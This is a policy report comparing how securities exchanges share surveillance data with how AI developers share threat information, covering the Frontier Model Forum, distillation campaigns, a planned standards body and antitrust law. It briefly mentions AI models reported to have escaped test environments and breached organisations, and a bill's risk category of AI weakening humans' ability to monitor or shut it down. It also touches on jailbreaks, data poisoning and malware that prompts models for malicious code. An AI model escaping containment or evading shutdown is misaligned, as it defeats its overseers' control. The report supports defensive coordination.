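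The Intermarket Surveillance Group's *Membership* page lists four questions for applicants. Can the exchange obtain trading records, including traders' identities? Can it share them without breaking bank secrecy laws? Would it discipline a member firm that refused a request? Do its rules prohibit abuses such as insider trading (trading on important information that is not public)? An exchange with no power over its brokers might have little information to share, even if it promised to help.

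In the earlier example, a trader bought call options on venue B and then drove up the share price on venue A. An alert at venue B flags a customer who made $10 million on options that expired the same day. Staff there know which share the options depend on, so they know which exchange to ask. They find the right person at venue A through the group's contact lists and request the records of everyone who bought the share heavily before the close. If venue A's data show only which broker placed the orders, its staff get the customer's name from the broker. Venue B can then check whether the same person was behind both sets of trades.

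Securities exchanges in the United States routinely send one another some trading data without a request, through two industry companies, the Securities Industry Automation Corporation and the Options Clearing Corporation. The group also administers a system that consolidates the options exchanges' order records, according to the SEC's *Staff Paper on Cross-Market Regulatory Coordination* (2020).

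Otherwise, members share information only when another member asks for it and needs it. The recipient must keep it confidential and may use it only for regulatory work, not for marketing or any other competitive purpose. The recipient may not pass it to anyone else, including a government, unless the supplier gives written permission or the agreement provides for it.

These limits make sense because exchanges compete for the same brokers' business, and a rival's customer records would be valuable to a sales department. An exchange might also hesitate to send records abroad if a foreign government could obtain them without its knowledge. The limits cause some delay, since an exchange that uncovers a crime with another member's data may need permission before it can show those data to the police.

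A bigger weakness is that someone has to become suspicious before anyone requests data. If a trader splits a position across exchanges so that none of them raises an alert, no request goes out. AI providers would also find it harder to know whom to ask. An exchange can tell which markets to ask from the share an options contract depends on, but a suspicious prompt does not show which other AI companies the user has accounts with.

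### The US working group on duplicate inquiries

By 2020, US exchanges also worried that several of them would investigate the same conduct. The Consolidated Audit Trail, the common database of US orders and trades, was about to let each exchange see trading on all the others. Several exchanges could then notice the same pattern and send the same broker separate demands for documents.

In April 2020, 23 exchanges and FINRA announced a voluntary working group within the ISG's US subgroup to reduce "unnecessary regulatory duplication" (FINRA, *Cross-Market Regulation Working Group*, 2020). Staff from the participating bodies discuss their current surveillance, investigations and enforcement cases. A firm that receives overlapping requests can complain to a dedicated email address at each exchange group.

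The working group was still operating in July 2024, when it issued *Reminding SRO Members and Member Organizations of the CMRWG* (2024), and it had one more exchange than before. Neither notice gives the number of duplicate inquiries the group has prevented.

### Delegating insider-trading surveillance to FINRA

US law makes every exchange responsible for policing its own members, so a broker that belongs to ten exchanges could face ten examinations under much the same rules. To reduce this duplication, Congress authorised the SEC in 1975 to relieve an exchange of part of its duty when another self-regulatory organisation takes it on. In 1976 the SEC adopted Rule 17d-2, which lets exchanges propose a plan for dividing the work. Once the SEC approves the plan, an exchange is no longer legally responsible for the duties assigned to another organisation.

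Since 2008, one of these plans has made FINRA responsible for detecting insider trading in US-listed shares, whichever participating exchange they trade on. FINRA also investigates suspected violations and brings disciplinary cases. In May 2026, the SEC approved adding two new exchanges, MX2 and the Texas Stock Exchange (*Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2*, 2026). The plan now covers 20 exchanges, all of which must also belong to the ISG.

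The agreement applies to brokers that are members of both FINRA and at least one of the exchanges. A separate contract covers brokers outside FINRA. Every year, each exchange certifies which of its rules concern insider trading, and FINRA confirms that they belong on the common list. FINRA's staff need this step to know which rules they are enforcing for each exchange.

The exchanges must give FINRA any information it needs for the work, including details of their own unfinished disciplinary investigations. FINRA may use this information only for its duties under the plan. The agreement also settles several practical questions that any group of competitors would face if they shared one surveillance body:

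- **Cost.** An exchange with less than 1 per cent of US share trades pays $6,250 a quarter, and one with between 1 and 2 per cent pays $18,750. Larger exchanges pay their percentage of FINRA's total charge.
- **Oversight.** A committee of the exchanges meets up to four times a year, and the SEC may observe. FINRA reports how many alerts its systems generated, how many became new cases, how long cases have been open and how many it referred to the SEC.
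- **Independence.** The exchanges can question FINRA's fees and audit them, but they cannot force it to change how it investigates.
- **Liability.** The parties are generally not liable to one another for errors or delays. The exceptions include gross negligence, wilful misconduct and breach of confidentiality.
- **Exit.** An exchange must normally give 180 days' notice and obtain the SEC's approval before it leaves.

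An exchange can also hire FINRA under an ordinary contract, known as a regulatory services agreement. The exchange then keeps its legal duty and has to supervise FINRA's work. By 2020, FINRA's surveillance under the plans and contracts covered all US share trading but only about 45 per cent of options volume, according to the SEC staff paper.

For some matters, the options exchanges instead divide the brokers among themselves, and each exchange monitors certain accounts at the brokers assigned to it. This saves a broker from answering to many exchanges. However, a customer who splits orders among several brokers could be monitored by several exchanges, with none responsible for the whole position.

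### How regulators obtain records from abroad

FINRA and the US exchanges have no authority over a bank in Singapore or a broker in London. National regulators get records from such firms for one another under the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), their worldwide association.

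A regulator that signs the memorandum must be able to supply records detailed enough to reconstruct every securities and derivatives transaction under investigation, including the related payments into and out of bank and brokerage accounts. For each trade, the records must identify the account holder, the beneficial owner, the amount, the time, the price and the bank or broker that handled it. If the beneficial owner is a local company, the regulator must be able to find out who controls it.

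Secrecy laws should not prevent a signatory from collecting these records or sending them abroad. A team of specialists from other regulators checks each applicant's laws before IOSCO invites it to sign.

A regulator requesting help describes the facts, the laws that someone may have broken, the records it needs and why they would be useful. The other regulator can refuse if complying would break its own country's law or harm the public or national interest. It can also generally refuse if its country has already started a criminal case against the same people over the same facts. It must give reasons for any refusal.

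It may not refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its own jurisdiction. A similar rule would be useful to AI providers, whose terms of use differ. Without one, a company could ignore a question about a user whose conduct broke only the other company's rules.

Signatories to the memorandum also promise to make reasonable efforts to volunteer information that would help another regulator, whereas the ISG's practice is to wait for requests. Signatories can use what they receive in civil or criminal proceedings, or give it to an exchange for surveillance if the exchange keeps it confidential and does not use it for competitive advantage.

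None of these promises is legally binding, though IOSCO can expel a signatory that is no longer willing or able to keep them. Regulators exchanged information under the memorandum 6,359 times in 2024, up from 526 times in 2006, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report* for 2024. The number of signatories also grew, to 130 by the end of 2024, so the increase does not show how much more each regulator was sharing. The figures also do not show how many exchanges led to a successful case.

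#### The enhanced memorandum

The original memorandum covers transactions but does not specifically mention orders that never become trades. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) adds records of all orders, "whether or not executed", which investigators need in spoofing cases.

Signatories to the enhanced version must also be able to obtain auditors' working papers and compel a person to attend an interview, though not to answer questions. They must either freeze assets for a foreign regulator or help it use the local procedure for doing so. They must acknowledge a request within seven working days.

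Regulators with the fullest powers can obtain telephone and internet companies' records of a subscriber's name, address and payment details. Internet records also include network addresses and the times of each session. Anthropic used much the same details to link the accounts in distillation campaigns. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the memorandum does not require regulators to be able to obtain the content of messages from these companies or intercept calls. The memorandum also sets no minimum time for the companies to keep records, so evidence may disappear before a request arrives.

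A regulator that cannot obtain telephone and internet records may sign up to only the other powers. Even so, only 32 jurisdictions had applied by the end of 2024, and IOSCO set up a working group to find out why members were applying more slowly than expected. A likely reason is that many would need new legislation.

### Sharing agreements as a condition for bitcoin funds

In the United States, surveillance sharing also became central to a dispute over whether ordinary investors could buy bitcoin through the stock market. Several firms wanted to launch funds that would hold bitcoin and sell shares traded on an exchange. An exchange needed the SEC's approval to list the shares, and the law required the exchange's rules to be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation.

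The SEC was concerned that someone could manipulate bitcoin's price on a lightly regulated platform and profit from the fund's shares on a stock exchange. The stock exchange could address this with a surveillance-sharing agreement, but only if its partner was a regulated bitcoin market "of significant size". The SEC judged this more by whether a manipulator would probably also have to trade on that market than by its trading volume. If the manipulator did trade there, the partner would have records of those trades.

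The exchanges proposed CME, which lists bitcoin futures and, like them, belongs to the ISG. The SEC repeatedly rejected their proposals because they had not shown that CME's market was significant in this sense. At the same time, the SEC allowed funds that held CME bitcoin futures, and it relied on the same kind of agreement to protect those funds.

Grayscale, one of the rejected firms, challenged the difference in treatment in court and won. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda later said the judges found that the prices of bitcoin and bitcoin futures were closely correlated. The SEC had not explained why an agreement with CME protected investors in one kind of fund but not the other.

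On 10 January 2024, the SEC approved 11 funds in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2024). It still did not accept that CME's market was of significant size, but it found the agreement with CME an adequate alternative because manipulating bitcoin would probably also disturb CME's futures prices, where CME's staff could notice it.

To support this, the SEC calculated the correlation between price changes in CME futures and those on two bitcoin platforms, Coinbase and Kraken, from March 2021 to October 2023. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the prices moved in perfect proportion. The lowest correlations for the whole period were 98.4 per cent for hourly changes, 94.2 per cent for five-minute changes and 76.9 per cent for one-minute changes. In the weakest three months, the one-minute figure fell to 67.9 per cent.

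The correlation is good evidence that the two markets generally move together, but weaker evidence that CME would detect manipulation. Most hourly price changes presumably come from news and ordinary trading. A manipulator may need to distort the price for only a few minutes, and the correlation is lowest over the shortest periods. The SEC also tested only two platforms, while bitcoin trades on many others.

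Even if CME's staff notice a strange movement in futures, they may not be able to identify who caused it, because CME does not monitor trading in bitcoin itself. If the manipulator traded only on a bitcoin platform outside the agreement, CME would have no record of the account. The SEC therefore found only that the agreement could "be reasonably expected to assist" in surveillance, not that it would stop manipulation or always allow CME to identify a culprit.

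In September 2025, the SEC replaced this case-by-case analysis with general standards for funds that hold commodities, including crypto assets. An exchange can now list a fund without individual approval if each commodity meets one of three conditions. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc* (2025) describes two of them. The first is that the commodity trades on a market that is a member of the ISG and from which the exchange can obtain trading information. The second is that futures on the commodity have been available on a regulated US futures exchange for at least six months, and the listing exchange has a surveillance-sharing agreement with that futures exchange.

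The remaining condition is that a US exchange already lists a fund with at least 40 per cent exposure to the commodity, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Crypto and Commodity-Based ETPs Poised to Boom* (2025). A fund that meets none of the conditions still needs individual approval from the SEC.

The new standards are faster and more predictable, but they make the agreement an entry requirement, and an exchange relying on the futures condition no longer has to show that manipulation would affect futures prices. An AI regulator that required companies to join a sharing scheme could make the same trade-off, since it could easily check membership but would not learn from it whether the other members hold useful records.

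### Requests, delegation and pooled data

US exchanges use three designs for surveillance across markets, often in combination.

| | Answering requests | Delegating to one body | Pooling all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | ISG | FINRA's insider-trading plan | Consolidated Audit Trail |
| Who looks across venues | The exchange with a suspicion | FINRA | Any exchange or FINRA |
| What can start an inquiry | An alert on one venue | An alert from trading on any venue | An alert from trading on any venue |
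| Who is responsible | Each exchange | FINRA, for the matters in the plan | Each exchange, unless a plan says otherwise |
| Main weakness | Nobody asks if nobody is suspicious | A failure at FINRA affects every venue | Several exchanges may investigate, or each may leave it to another |

Pooling data gives investigators the most complete view, but someone must still search the data and act on the results, which did not happen promptly in the Jane Street case. Pooling is also hard to do well. In a review of 34 jurisdictions, IOSCO found that some markets with several trading venues had trouble collecting and comparing their data.

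Delegation makes it clear which organisation is responsible for surveillance, but it also means relying heavily on that organisation. When SEC staff considered centralising more surveillance in 2020, they asked how exchanges should choose the lead organisation, how to control its conflicts of interest and who should receive the fines. They also recognised that several exchanges examining the same trades can bring more expertise to a case, so some duplication may be worth keeping.

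An agreement to answer one another's requests for information is the easiest design to adopt, because members keep their own rules and records and need to agree only on what they will supply and how others may use it. The insider-trading plan depends on a statute that lets the SEC relieve exchanges of a duty, and AI providers have no comparable duty to transfer. They could hire a common surveillance body by contract, but each company would remain responsible for misuse of its own service, just as an exchange remains responsible when it hires FINRA under a services agreement.

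## Agreements by which AI developers share threat information

The Frontier Model Forum announced the main agreement among AI developers on 28 March 2025, after working for a year with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share. The agreement came more than 40 years after the Intermarket Surveillance Group, and its members have published far less about how it works than the Group's members have about theirs. Developers also warn one another directly and publish reports on the misuse they find.

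### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are parties to a voluntary "side agreement", as the Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). They may share three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

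- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about potential threat actors, methods of attack and "cyber-threat indicators", which are technical traces of an attack.
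- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

This definition of a threat does not cover all misuse. On a plain reading, the agreement would not cover OpenAI's warning to Anthropic about the operator in Kenya who used Claude to write fake political posts. As far as anyone has reported, the operator did not break into the model or manipulate it, and the posts had nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

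The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for shared information. A company may use it to detect threats, including by building profiles of the people behind them, and to monitor its own service for unauthorised access or misuse. The company may also look for the same weakness in its own systems, strengthen its safeguards, test its models and prepare for incidents. Finally, it may use the information in safety research, in its internal safety policies and in training that closes a known safety gap.

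If Anthropic shared a jailbreak, for example, Google could try it on Gemini and train Gemini to resist it. Google's sales staff would not be allowed to use it to persuade Anthropic's customers to switch. The exchanges' agreement contains a similar restriction.

The Forum describes its channel as secure and confidential, with legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders do not know whether a member may pass a warning to the police, how long it may keep a suspect's name or what happens if it breaches confidentiality. Meserole asked lawmakers for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that companies are still worried about the legal position.

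### What the members have shared

By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that are "dual-use", meaning they can serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

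In May, the Frontier Model Forum reported that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. Neither update gives the number of warnings, the time members took to respond or a case in which one company's information helped another find someone misusing its models. The examples of shared material are weaknesses and protocols, so it is unclear how often members share information about people.

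The Forum has good reasons to keep live investigations secret, but publishing totals for how often members use the channel would reveal little. IOSCO publishes annual totals for its own memorandum. Without similar figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members use the channel daily or a few times a year.

Members also need to know which warnings are urgent. In November 2026, the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the rating would depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, its scope and how easily people can use it. The rating would help a company decide which safeguard to repair first, but not how seriously to take a warning about a particular customer.

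### Sharing on distillation

The clearest sign that members share information about particular adversaries is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026). It reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation that broke their terms of service.

None of the three updates listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page mentions distillation. In his written testimony in June, Meserole called distillation a serious security risk because the copied model gains the original's capabilities without its safeguards. He added that legal guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable" to companies deciding what to share, but he did not say that members were already exchanging data about it.

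The Forum has not published what information the three companies share. The most useful details would presumably be those Anthropic used to link accounts on its own service, such as payment methods, network addresses and the timing of requests. With these, Google could check whether the people behind a group of accounts that Anthropic had banned were also using Gemini.

Distillation is difficult to cover in an agreement limited to safety and security, because sharing information about it also protects developers' revenue. Opening thousands of fraudulent accounts is a form of unauthorised access, and a capable model without safeguards can be dangerous. But cheap copies also take business from the companies whose models they imitate. Chinese state media presented the collaboration as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid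 to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

### Direct tips and published reports

The best-documented warnings between AI companies appear in the companies' own threat reports. OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operator, and Anthropic alerted other companies to the dating fraud and the platform for life scientists. It is unclear whether any of these warnings went through the Forum.

A direct tip can be quick and can identify a specific account, but it depends on an employee knowing whom to contact at a competitor and deciding to tell them. A small developer without such contacts may receive no tips. Exchanges address this problem with the Intermarket Surveillance Group's contact lists and regular meetings.

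When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Frontier Model Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to learn of the findings, according to the Forum's March 2025 announcement.

Published reports are available to every developer, and some are specific enough to act on. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts described malware that asked general-purpose AI models to write malicious functions for it on demand. Any provider that read the report could look for similar requests in its own traffic. Meserole cited this case to Congress, and his other evidence of AI-assisted hacking also came from public reports by Google and Anthropic.

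But suspects can read these reports too, so companies have a reason to leave out the details another provider would need to find the same customer. For example, Anthropic withheld its metadata on the distillation campaigns. Reports can also come late. Anthropic's 2026 threat report included operations the company had disrupted up to nine months earlier, which gave the people behind them time to open accounts elsewhere.

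### Developers outside the agreement

Elon Musk's xAI does not belong to the Forum, although Chinese developers have allegedly distilled its models too. In May 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed agreements that allow the US government to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials learn from such tests what a model can do, but xAI does not find out through them that another company has banned one of its customers.

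No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum either. Several are suspects in the distillation cases, so the members are unlikely to invite them soon. A person whom all six members have banned can still use a Chinese model. Chinese developers can read the published threat reports, but they cannot use the agreement to ask a US company about a customer.

Meta, which released its Llama models with open weights that anyone can download and run, is a party to the agreement, but open-weight developers outside the Forum are not. Open-weight developers have few usage records to share, but they could benefit from hearing about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, because they cannot recall it afterwards.

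In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chip company Nvidia, announced plans for another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). It would handle threat intelligence related to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and could give companies outside the Forum a place to share their findings.

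### Plans to include other companies and governments

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum intended to try sharing threat information with non-members, starting with other developers of highly capable models. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and in June Meserole named only the six existing members as parties to it.

The Forum also wants to explore sharing with governments. Many developers already have voluntary channels to US agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Meserole advised lawmakers to improve these channels because new institutions would take longer to earn companies' trust.

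Others consider the existing channels inadequate. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the status quo insufficient because a handful of companies held most of the expertise while the government was "playing catch-up". Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an "AI threat fusion center". US fusion centres are offices where several agencies combine their intelligence.

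In July 2026, the White House announced a more limited information-sharing group, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In it, AI developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems had found. This could help a hospital repair its software before criminals attack it, but the announcement did not include tracing a user across several AI companies.

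### The planned standards body

Three of the Forum's members want a more powerful organisation. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in July, when he called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release.

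Unnamed sources later supplied more details. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 and run it without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

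*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李 that draws on The Information's reporting, gives the fullest public account of the body's tasks. The body would support outside testing of models, accredit auditors and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, but the body could include them later if their models became capable enough.

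None of these tasks involves examining usage records or linking accounts at different companies. The companies would therefore copy FINRA's role in setting standards but not its surveillance across exchanges. The body would also lack FINRA's legal authority, so a developer that disliked one of its decisions could leave.

In late September, the companies had not decided who could join the body or what enforcement powers it would have. The White House has since given developers of the most capable models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and members of Congress have drafted three bills to create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator could give an industry body legal backing, as the SEC does for FINRA, or take over much of its work.

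### The August 2026 open letter

A much larger group of companies endorsed sharing in principle in August 2026. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, had signed an open letter on cyber defence. AI models had recently escaped test environments and breached several organisations. According to TechInformed, the letter later had more than 150 signatories, including Microsoft, major banks and Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open-weight models.

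*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a jointly signed letter published by OpenAI, urges governments to strengthen existing channels for threat intelligence and security companies to share intelligence and tested procedures. It says AI developers should give "credible threat assessments" to governments, security partners and open-source software maintainers, but does not list competing AI developers among the recipients.

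The letter's signatories set no deadlines and accepted no duty to send or answer a warning, so a company could sign and never share anything. The letter is useful mainly as evidence of broad support, including from organisations that do not belong to the Forum.

### Comparison with the exchanges' agreement

| | Intermarket Surveillance Group | Frontier Model Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What members share | Trading records, including customers' identities | Information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities |
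| What starts the sharing | Usually another member's request | A member's decision to share |
| Permitted use | Regulatory work | Nine safety and security uses |
| Members' duty to police users | Set by law for US exchanges | No comparable general duty |
| Outside supervision | None of the group, but the SEC supervises US securities exchanges | None announced |
| Penalty for silence | None known within the group, but a US exchange that neglects its duties can lose its registration | None announced |

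The Forum has not announced any duty to answer another member's request, any outside audit or any penalty for a member that never shares anything. The exchanges' group is itself not much stricter, but it works better for surveillance because its members have customer records they can share and US exchanges have a legal duty to look for abuse. An exchange that ignored another's request might later have to explain to the SEC why it had missed a manipulator.

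AI companies also gain less from sending a warning than from receiving one. A developer that reports a jailbreak in its own model reveals a weakness to its closest competitors, who get the immediate benefit. The developer benefits later if they share warnings in return. This exchange may work among six companies that deal with one another repeatedly and can notice who never contributes, but it will be harder to sustain if dozens of developers join.

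### The dispute over narrow, voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that limiting the agreement to a few well-defined categories brings together the staff who can fix a problem and gives them useful information, while broad sharing would overwhelm them with reports that lack context. It adds that fear of lawsuits or of losing a competitive advantage would discourage companies from sharing.

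Much of the published criticism concerns the leading companies' wider attempts to regulate themselves, not the agreement. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant US laboratories of using safety as a cover for a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect. According to Stan, Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. 李 recounted that a person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the planned standards body and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations.

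Gomez's question about who can participate also applies to the agreement. The Forum's reasoning supports limiting what members share more strongly than it supports limiting membership. A seventh developer could use a warning about a jailbreak just as well as the six members could. If it never receives the warning, its service may become more attractive to people the members have blocked.

Developers that share only clear and important signals may also fail to detect misuse that someone divides among several providers. Each company may hold only weak evidence, such as a few odd requests or a reused payment card, and see no reason to share it. FINRA can find activity divided in this way because it sees nearly all US share trading. AI developers could copy that approach only by pooling far more information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

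## Competition, privacy and liability law on sharing between AI companies

Unlike a US exchange, an AI provider has no general legal duty to police its users. Before it warns a rival about a customer, its lawyers therefore have to check whether the warning would break competition law, violate the customer's privacy or expose the company to a lawsuit. In the United States, the answer depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

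### How antitrust law treats shared information

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without examining their effects, such as competitors fixing prices or dividing up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". Under this rule, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, but they may still lose if they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

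Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, so the result depends on what the companies exchange. If Anthropic told Google what it would charge next month, Google could raise its own prices with less fear of losing customers. If the two companies agreed on a release date, neither would have to hurry. But if Anthropic told Google that one payment card had funded 50 fraudulent accounts, the information wouldn't help Google charge more, and both companies would have as much reason to compete as before.

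Some safety information is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities, and a developer that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking capabilities also tells them something about its next product. The developer can reveal less by describing the capability without giving the model's name or release date.

Agreeing on how to respond to a warning is legally riskier than sending one. Competitors that jointly refuse to serve someone may be organising a boycott, which antitrust law can prohibit. Few people would object to several companies banning the same fraudster, but the distillation cases are more delicate because the suspects, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, compete with the companies that want to exclude them. Each provider would face less legal risk if it examined the evidence and decided for itself whether to close an account.

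#### The 2014 statement and business review letters

A close precedent is the joint policy statement issued in April 2014 by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law. The agencies wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and differs from prices, output and business plans. The statement suggests that sharing jailbreaks and network addresses carries little antitrust risk, but the agencies wrote it years before commercial chatbots and did not discuss lists of suspect customers.

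Companies that want a more specific answer can describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which officials state whether they currently intend to challenge the plan. In October 2014 the department gave a favourable letter to CyberPoint, which was planning a platform for members to share data about cyberattacks anonymously. The department can later change its mind, and a letter does not stop a private plaintiff from suing for three times its claimed losses.

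#### EU competition law

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, also distinguishes between types of information. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanging future prices can be illegal even without proof that it affected the market. For less sensitive information, the Commission examines the likely effects. Companies can defend a harmful exchange if it produces benefits that they share with consumers, is indispensable to those benefits and leaves enough competition.

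EU law is also strict about receiving sensitive information. Courts presume that a company uses what a competitor tells it unless the company publicly distances itself or reports the exchange to the authorities. If a provider receives a threat report containing a rival's sales figures, ignoring them is therefore not enough. The Commission suggests that companies limit who sees sensitive material, for instance to a small team with no role in pricing or sales.

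### The Senate's antitrust bill

A U.S. Senate bill would replace some of this case-by-case judgment with a safe harbour, a provision that protects specified conduct if its conditions are met. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced on 23 July 2026, would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law.

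Any two or more "non-Federal entities" could use the exemption. The bill takes this term from the 2015 cybersecurity law, where it includes companies, nonprofits and state governments but not foreign powers. A cloud host, a reseller or a developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI, could therefore take part.

They could exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, about any of six risks:

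- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with serious consequences for security or public health.
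- AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- A model is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill's definition of unauthorised access includes "systematic querying" intended to copy a model's capabilities. This seems to describe the distillation campaigns, but companies might have trouble relying on it because several of the accused Chinese developers are private companies, and a US provider might be unable to show that China's government owns, controls or directs them. The provider could instead argue that a copied model without safeguards would help people build weapons.

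Many other cases would fall outside the exemption. The Kenyan political posts and the Chinese dating fraud involved none of the six risks, at least on the published facts. Companies could still warn one another about such users, but ordinary antitrust law would apply.

#### Purpose, proof and prohibited conduct

Companies would have to share in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, though the bill allows an insubstantial part of the conduct to have another purpose. In a distillation case, a court would have to decide whether protecting revenue was an insubstantial part of the developer's motive.

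The bill would bar recipients from using the information for commercial purposes, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does, and would require them to have reasonable internal controls against such use.

The exemption would be an affirmative defence, which companies could raise after someone sued them. They would then have to prove that they had more likely than not met the conditions. This would give companies more protection than a policy statement but would not spare them the cost of a lawsuit.

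When companies share information or assistance, the bill would not permit them to fix prices, divide up or monopolise a market, organise a boycott, or exchange information about prices or costs. Anthropic could tell OpenAI why it had closed an account, but if the two companies agreed never to serve that customer, that might count as a boycott and lose them the exemption.

A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce a listed risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests. The bill's list of prohibited conduct covers information sharing but not these agreements, presumably because a joint delay is itself a restriction on competition.

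The attorney general could ask a court to stop either kind of cooperation. The companies would lose their protection from such an order if they could not prove good faith and an exclusive purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall.

The bill does not change privacy law or protect a provider from a customer's lawsuit over disclosed prompts. It also does not require anyone to share anything.

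#### The earlier House amendment

Representative Bob Latta had proposed much of the same language in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) also covers coordinated delay, but it gives the FTC a larger role and leaves companies with less certainty.

| | House amendment, June 2026 | Senate bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated delay | Companies may exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Companies may make the agreement itself |
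| Who receives notice of a delay | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who may ask a court to intervene | The attorney general or the FTC | The attorney general |
| How companies can lose protection | Either agency determines that they lack good faith or are acting unreasonably against competition | They fail to prove their case, or the attorney general shows that overall AI risk would probably rise |
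| Distillation | A form of unauthorised access | Also listed by name among the threats from foreign adversaries |

Under the House version, an official could remove the exemption by finding bad faith, so a company could not be sure of keeping it after a change of administration. The Senate version leaves more of the decision to a court.

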